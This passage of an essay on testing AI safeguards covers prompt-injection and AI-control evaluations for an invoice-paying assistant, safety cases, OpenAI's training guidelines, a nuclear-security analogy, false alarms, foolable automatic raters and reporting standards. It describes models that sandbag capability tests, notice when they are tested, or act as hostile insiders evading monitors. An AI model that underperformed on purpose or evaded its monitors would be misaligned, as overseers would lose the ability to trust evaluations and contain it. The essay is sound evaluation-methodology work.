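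The formula also assumes that the testers picked their scenarios at random and didn't change the defence during testing. Most testers instead write their scenarios by hand. If they also repair the defence after each successful attack and report only the last run on the same scenarios, the 3/n limit is meaningless, because they kept making repairs until no attack succeeded.

### From a control evaluation to a safety case

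A safety case is supposed to supply the premises that a passed test doesn't. It has to show that a system is safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A control evaluation can provide only part of the evidence for that.

For the invoice assistant, the argument might go like this:

1. The evaluators have identified the ways in which a hostile assistant could do serious damage in this job.
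2. A red team with the assistant's access tried to cause each kind of damage and rarely succeeded before the safeguards stopped it.
3. The red team was at least as good at beating these safeguards as the assistant will be.
4. The firm will use the assistant under the conditions of the test, with the same tools and monitor and equally prompt staff.
5. The damage that could still get through is small enough to accept.

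If all five premises are true, the firm has a good reason to use the assistant. The control evaluation directly supports only the premise about how rarely the red team succeeded.

The premise about the red team's skill is the weakest. The firm can inspect its own working conditions, and its managers can argue openly about how much loss to accept, but nobody can make a hostile assistant show how well it would attack if it tried. Evaluators usually rely on separate tests of the model's abilities, and a model that did badly on purpose would make the red team look strong enough when it wasn't. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of independent experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this worry harder to dismiss.

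The list of possible damage may also be incomplete. Before July 2026, few evaluators would probably have included hundreds of agents attacking another company to find out how a test was scoring them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is an early attempt by a developer to say what a safety case should contain. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it achieves. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

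The guidelines address some of the weak points above. Under them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should also set thresholds for blocking. The guidelines also recommend using models from partway through training to attack the surrounding infrastructure. This makes the premise about skill more plausible, because the attacker is similar to the system the safeguards must contain. The attacker may still hold back, however.

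OpenAI also has people attack the safety case itself. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is sound. This process applies the idea of letting the attacker move second to the reasoning instead of the software. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model, so the reliability of the review depends heavily on how independent the auditors are.

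The guidelines cover only this kind of training and not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express points out, and conditions differ between the two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company trains its models without live internet access and relies heavily on that isolation. Once people are using the model for practical work, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour, and it requires a new safety review before each stage. A red team's failure to escape from the training environment is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that a firm has connected to its inbox and bank.

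### How nuclear plants limit the attacker

A firm concerned about outside attackers has no particular model whose skill it could estimate, but it can still specify how strong an attacker its safeguards must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates security at power plants this way.

The NRC requires nuclear plants to defend against a defined set of attackers, called the "design basis threat", rather than every conceivable attack. The public version includes a group of well-trained, armed people who are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy and may attack from several directions. It also covers help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. Under a separate rule, plants don't have to protect themselves against enemies of the United States, such as a foreign army.

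The NRC tests each plant against this description with mock attacks, normally at least once every three years. A trained team with simulated weapons plays the attackers, and the plant's guards try to stop them before they could damage the reactor. If the guards win, the NRC can say that the plant withstood this team within the written limit, without claiming that nobody could ever succeed.

A firm could write something similar for its invoice assistant. The outsider might know the full design of the safeguards, have practised on a copy, use the best attacking model on public sale and send up to 200 invoices a month. The inside threat might be the assistant itself, which can read the whole inbox and write any tool call but can't edit the supplier list. These limits would give a definite meaning to the claim that no attacker within them would succeed. One document would then cover the worst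 cases for both prompt-injection defence and AI control, much as the NRC has long treated outsiders and insiders as parts of the same threat.

The description also comes from the regulator rather than the plant. A developer who sets the limit on the attacker after seeing the results can easily pick an attacker that the defence already stops. An outside body would be best placed to set the limit, but a developer's own limit is worth more if the developer publishes it before the test.

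The comparison is limited because attacking models get stronger much faster than armed attackers do, so a three-year cycle would be far too slow for them. The NRC tightened its description after the attacks of September 2001, but armed attackers don't get much stronger in ordinary years. Someone who learns to break into one plant also still has to assemble a team for the next, whereas an invoice that works against one firm's assistant might work against every firm that uses the same one.

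### Tasks completed, false alarms and staff time

A safeguard that blocks every payment would pass any test that measures only attack success, so testers also have to record how many user tasks the agent still completes. An average across task types can obscure the result that matters to a particular buyer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that, with Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed at 31.9% for banking but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% for messaging and from 56.3% to 28.5% for office work. A firm that only wants help with payments might accept those losses. Testers should also measure task completion without an attack, since most invoices are genuine.

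False alarms are easy to underestimate because real thefts are rare. Let π be the share of payments that are thefts, r the share of thefts that the monitor flags and f the share of honest payments that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{theft}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a theft, and the monitor flags 95% of thefts and 1% of honest payments. For every 10,000 payments, staff would then review about 100 false alarms and at most one real theft. At six minutes per alarm, that would take about ten hours.

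Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limits how long a real attack can continue, but a false alarm can also stop legitimate work if staff don't identify it in time.

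Overloaded reviewers tend to approve everything, so the demands on their time affect security as well as cost. LaunchSafe's protocol counts how often a system asks its user for approval, partly for this reason. Testers should give reviewers a normal workload, mix the red team's payments in with honest ones, and record how many bad requests people approve.

When testers compare two monitors, they should set both to raise the same number of false alarms. Otherwise the stricter monitor will look better at catching thefts even if it is no better at telling them from honest payments.

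### Who decides that an attack worked

These figures are only as reliable as the method used to judge whether each attack succeeded. Many tests use a language model or a trained classifier, because people can't read thousands of transcripts. Nasr and colleagues found that these automatic raters can be fooled. Because the raters are machine-learning models, an attacking program optimised for a high score may exploit their errors instead of beating the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

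The earlier rule that a working attack proves a weakness therefore applies only when someone has confirmed that the attack worked. Missing real successes has the opposite effect and makes a defence look too strong. If a rater notices only 80% of real successes, a clean result in 129 scenarios gives an upper limit of 2.9% on the attack success rate instead of 2.3%. Even the 2.9% limit holds only if the rater misses successes at random, and an attacker who fools the safeguard may be likely to fool the rater in the same way.

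This problem is especially awkward for control evaluators who use similar models as monitor and rater. If the monitor misclassifies a malicious payment as innocent, the rater may do the same, and the results would then omit the most successful attacks.

Ordinary code that checks the bank's records avoids most of this, but someone still has to define success sensibly. Kurakin and colleagues used code to compare the agent's tool call with the one the attacker wanted. A call that recorded the right blood pressure but the wrong heart rate scored 0.82, below the threshold of 0.99, so it counted as a failure. That rule is reasonable for measuring precise control over a model, but in the invoice test it would count a payment to the thief's account as a failed attack if the amount was wrong. A person could check every recorded success and a random sample of the failures, and someone who knows what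 the firm would regard as a loss could review the scoring rules.

### Results that expire and attackers that nobody can borrow

A correct test result can become out of date even if nobody changes the safeguards. The firm may give the assistant a new tool, its supplier may replace the model, or a better attacker may appear. A safety case should therefore say which changes would make it invalid. Under OpenAI's guidelines, if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should also immediately start a plan to pause all training that depends on it. The firm could similarly suspend automatic payments until it has repeated the relevant part of the test. A fixed expiry date would also help, because the firm may not hear about a better attacker.

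Repeating a test requires the original attacker or one at least as strong, which is often impossible because researchers keep most adaptive attackers private. Kurakin and colleagues compared their own attacker with Siren, an open-source attack from Facebook Research. Siren succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios and their attacker in 6, and giving Siren more turns didn't seem to help.

A developer who used Siren because it was available could truthfully report an attack success rate of 2.5%, and readers could not know that a private attacker had done better. With so few successes, the difference between 2 and 6 could be partly luck, but other researchers can't run a larger comparison.

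Baek and colleagues selected 22 red-teaming studies that had each released at least one item, such as code, attack texts, data or evaluation scripts. They caution that a release lets others inspect the methods but doesn't show that the material is complete, that it runs or that anyone has reproduced the result.

A government institute or another trusted body could keep a strong attacker and run it on new defences when developers ask. Developers would learn how their defences did against a known attacker without getting access to it, and results from different years would be easier to compare. The body would need to limit how often a developer could submit the same defence, or the developer could keep adjusting it until that one attacker failed.

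### What a report should contain

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes a test protocol with an attacker who knows the policy and adapts to it, and measures usefulness, approval requests and added computation alongside attack success. Baek and colleagues compare studies by their assumptions about the attacker, the systems they tested, how they defined outcomes and what they made public. Most of the following list comes from these two papers, and the rest follows from the problems described above. It would suit both fields:

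- the exact versions of the model, tools and safeguards, and which of them the red team attacked;
- what the attacker wanted, knew, could control and could spend, and whether being caught ended the attack;
- how the attacker adapted to this defence, with results for fixed attacks and for the system without the defence;
- successes per attempt and per scenario, with the number of scenarios, how the testers chose them and how much repeated runs varied;
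- honest tasks completed, false alarms, approval requests, staff time and added computation;
- who or what decided that an attack had worked, and how many decisions a person checked;
- what others can obtain or rerun, and whether anyone has done so;
- which claim the result is meant to support, and what would make it out of date.

One objection is that developers will build defences to satisfy the list, as has already happened with fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that keep attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They ask developers not to treat the attacks in their paper as a target either.

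The list is somewhat harder to exploit because it covers what the testers did, not which attacks a defence has to stop. A developer could still choose easy scenarios and a weak attacker and fill in every line honestly, but readers could see those choices unless a regulator or customer had reduced the report to a single pass mark. Baek and colleagues avoid this in their review by describing how mature each kind of evidence is instead of combining everything into one score. Buyers could also insist that someone other than the developer choose some of the attacks after the defence is finished, and that these attacks change from one test to the next.
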